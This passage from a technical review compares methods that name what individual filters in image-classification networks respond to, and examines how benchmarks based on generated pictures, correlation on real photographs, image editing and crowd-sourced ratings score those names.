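3. The filter's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score on the scoreboard.

In a final round, the language model summarises the three best concepts as one broader concept, which LINE also scores. The highest-scoring concept becomes the name. The language model receives no images, and LINE never uses the position of the filter's response.

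For one filter in a ResNet-50 trained on places, the scoreboard started with "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the second round, the language model followed up "pool table" with "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third it proposed "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. The remaining rounds all stayed with weights and bars, and rounds eight and nine were wasted on proposing "dumbbell" and "barbell" again. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66. If the filter responds to games rooms as well as gyms, the search explored only the gyms.

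On average, the language model supplied the winning name for a quarter of the filters. The rest kept one of ImageNet's class names.

### LINE on generated pictures

These are the AUC scores that Zaigrajew and colleagues report for four convolutional networks, using *CoSy*'s procedure on 100 filters each:

| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
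| ResNet-18, places | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, places | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scores 0.87 here, down from 0.95 in the original benchmark, and INVERT scores 0.88, down from 0.96. One reason is that the word lists differed. Kopf and colleagues had added the dataset's class names to CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 common words. Zaigrajew and colleagues considered such additions an unfair boost and restored both methods' default lists, which left CLIP-Dissect without the class names that LINE starts from. The two experiments also sampled different filters, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 0.97 would be a very small lead over 0.95 or 0.96.

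LINE is also scored on the kind of evidence it optimises. It searches for the name whose Stable Diffusion XL pictures most activate the filter, and the benchmark then measures how strongly the same generator's pictures of that name activate the filter. If the generator tends to add a detail that activates the filter, LINE will find the names that bring out that detail, and those names will score well on the benchmark.

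To test how much this matters, Zaigrajew and colleagues searched with a different generator, FLUX, and scored the results as before. LINE's average AUC over six networks fell from 0.95 to 0.93, while the best other method scored 0.84. The particular generator therefore accounts for little of the lead. LINE may still gain an advantage from optimising on generated pictures in general, because two generators may share many characteristics.

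### LINE on real photographs

A second evaluation uses photographs from the validation set instead of generated pictures. SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, estimates how well a name matches each photograph. The score is the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the filter's activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

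The published values are in tenths, as the notation "×10⁻¹" indicates. A table of longer names confirms this, because it lists 1.11 for one version of LINE, and no correlation can exceed 1. After conversion, the results are:

| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, places | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
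| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, places | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

All of these correlations are very low. At a correlation of 0.05, the match with the name accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in a filter's activations. LINE scores highest on the ImageNet networks and Describe-and-Dissect on both places networks. If the methods' errors were independent, the gap of 0.013 on the smaller places network could easily be due to chance, while the gap of 0.021 on the larger one would be about 2.7 standard errors.

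LINE's search loop adds little on real photographs. The average correlation over six networks was 0.045 when LINE took the best name from the starting scoreboard and 0.047 after the full search. Most of the gain from refining names is on generated pictures, where the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95. Joining the three best names with "and" raised the correlation to 0.072. That fits the view that many filters respond to several things and a single phrase leaves most of them out.

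Zaigrajew and colleagues blame Describe-and-Dissect's low AUC on its use of crops, which they think lead to vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures", and they question whether cropping suits this kind of analysis. Their own results give little reason to abandon it. They didn't test Describe-and-Dissect without crops, and on real photographs Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect, which uses whole images, on all four of these networks. SIEVE also crops its images. A broad phrase may do better on one measure than the other because it can cover many of the photographs to which a filter responds moderately, yet score badly when the generator draws an arbitrary perched creature.

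### Taking the named thing away

Zaigrajew and colleagues' most direct test of a name was to edit real photographs. They prompted an image-editing model to remove the named object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing a volcano from photographs for one filter and a steam train for another reduced the filters' activations almost to zero.

This test could show whether a filter responds to lamps or to bedrooms, which generated pictures may not. Removing the lamp leaves an ordinary bedroom, so if the filter stops responding, the bedroom alone wasn't enough to activate it.

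The editing is not yet reliable. The model sometimes left part of the object in place or changed something else, and the edited picture sometimes had a different resolution, which alone may have lowered the activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues show examples, including failures, but don't report how often a name passes the test. They consider it necessary to inspect the edited pictures by hand.

### Which scores can separate a right name from a near miss

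*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the paper with the toy filter for pets, proposes sanity checks for the scores themselves. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that neither AUC nor MAD passes all of them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that correlation does pass, and that the usual practice of asking people about the top-activating images measures only recall.

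An enlarged version of the pet example shows why. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 10 show dogs, 10 show cats, 80 show other animals and 900 show no animals. A filter outputs 1 for every dog and cat and 0 for everything else. Assume also that the generator, when asked for an animal, draws a dog or cat one time in five, as in the dataset. If ties count as half a win in the AUC, three candidate names score as follows:

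| Name | Top-activating images that fit | AUC on generated pictures | Correlation over all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| pet | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The top images again can't show that "animal" is too broad. The AUC can't show that "dog" is too narrow, because generated dogs and cats both activate the filter more strongly than 980 of the 1,000 photographs and tie with the other 20. "Dog" and "pet" therefore get the same AUC, and their MAD is also identical. Only the correlation ranks "pet" above both "dog" and "animal".

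SIEVE's activation rate has the same weakness as AUC, because both measure only whether pictures of the named concept activate the filter. LaViSE's raters saw highlighted regions in top-activating photographs, which helps catch names taken from the background but not names that are too general.

### Asking people about all the photographs

Using correlation in a human study is expensive because someone has to decide for every photograph whether it shows the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $600 for a single name with three raters, and they found two ways to reduce the cost.

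The first is to choose the photographs more cleverly. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ are a filter's activation and the presence of the concept in photograph $i$, each shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is the average of their products:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \bar a_i\, \bar c_i$$

Most photographs contribute almost nothing to this average. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sample a photograph more often if the product is likely to be large, using SigLIP's estimate in place of the unknown $\bar c_i$. To avoid distorting the result, they weight each answer in inverse proportion to the photograph's chance of selection. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth as many photographs.

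The second concerns mistakes by the raters, who were wrong in about 13% of cases. That is serious for rare concepts. If 50 out of 50,000 photographs show lizards, single ratings would find about 43 of them, along with nearly 6,500 false ones. Oikarinen and colleagues combine ratings with a prior probability $p$ that the concept is present. With two raters who both answer yes and an error rate $\eta$, Bayes' rule gives

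$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{p\,(1-\eta)^2}{p\,(1-\eta)^2 + (1-p)\,\eta^2}$$

With $\eta = 0.13$ and a prior of 1%, two yes answers make the concept only 31% likely. With a 50% prior from SigLIP, they make it 98% likely. Using SigLIP's guesses as priors cut the cost about fivefold again. The final cost was 72 cents per name, for 90 photographs with two raters each.

### Five methods compared

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 100 units from the last stage of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. They chose five methods that had done well in an automatic comparison. MAIA gives a language model tools to run its own experiments, such as editing images. Linear Explanations describes a filter as a weighted sum of concepts, for example 3 × dog + 2 × cat, with weights chosen to predict the filter's activation on all the images as closely as possible. The study limited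 both Linear Explanations and INVERT to one concept per description.

These are the average correlations, first with the same 1% prior for every photograph and then with SigLIP's guesses as the prior:

| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, 1% prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
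| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to its use of the whole range of activations, whereas the other methods focus on the highest. They suggest that this is why the methods based on language models gave overly specific descriptions, and that the quality of those descriptions varied more from one filter to the next.

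The size of the lead is less certain. The version of Linear Explanations in the study learned its concepts from SigLIP's labels, so the SigLIP prior could favour it. With the fairer 1% prior, its lead over the next method is 0.021 on the ResNet-50 and 0.028 on the transformer, both only a little larger than their standard errors. Of the methods tested, Linear Explanations also has the training aim closest to what the study measures, as INVERT did in *CoSy*. Two of the study's researchers developed Linear Explanations, and they also worked on CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect.

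The automatic comparison also raises doubts about LINE's results on real photographs. It used SigLIP and ImageNet's validation photographs, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did, and covered what appears to be the same layer of a ResNet-50. Yet CLIP-Dissect scored 0.190 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.153, whereas in the LINE evaluation they scored 0.033 and 0.066, which reverses their order. Perhaps the two groups convert SigLIP's output differently, since one describes it as a probability and the other as a similarity. They also ran Describe-and-Dissect with different language models. Until someone explains the difference, a lead of one or two hundredths in either comparison deserves little weight.

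None of these comparisons by Kopf, Ji, Zaigrajew, Oikarinen and their colleagues includes LaViSE, though the tests could be applied to it. One could score the first word on each of its lists like any other name, and each remaining word as a separate concept. LaViSE's "gourmet" would be a useful case, because an image generator would have to depict a word with no obvious appearance.

### Strong activation and influence on the output

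All of these scores concern what makes a filter respond. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish this from how the filter affects the network's output, which they say would require different tests.

Ji and colleagues partly conflate a filter's selectivity with its contribution to decisions. They argue that some filters contribute nothing useful to decisions, and use the first stage of SIEVE to exclude them. But the ratio used in that stage, the 99th percentile to the median, measures only how selectively a filter responds. A filter's contribution to a class score in a ResNet's last stage also depends on its weight for that class. SIEVE could keep a highly selective filter with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.01, which adds 0.03 to the score, and discard a less selective one with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, which adds 0.4.

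Switching a filter off gives better evidence of its influence. Ji and colleagues switched off a ResNet-50 filter that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and the network's accuracy fell mostly for cats and related animals, which matches the filter's name. They saw a similar pattern in a vision transformer. They present these as individual examples, so it remains unknown how often a filter with a verified name also matters to the classes the name suggests.
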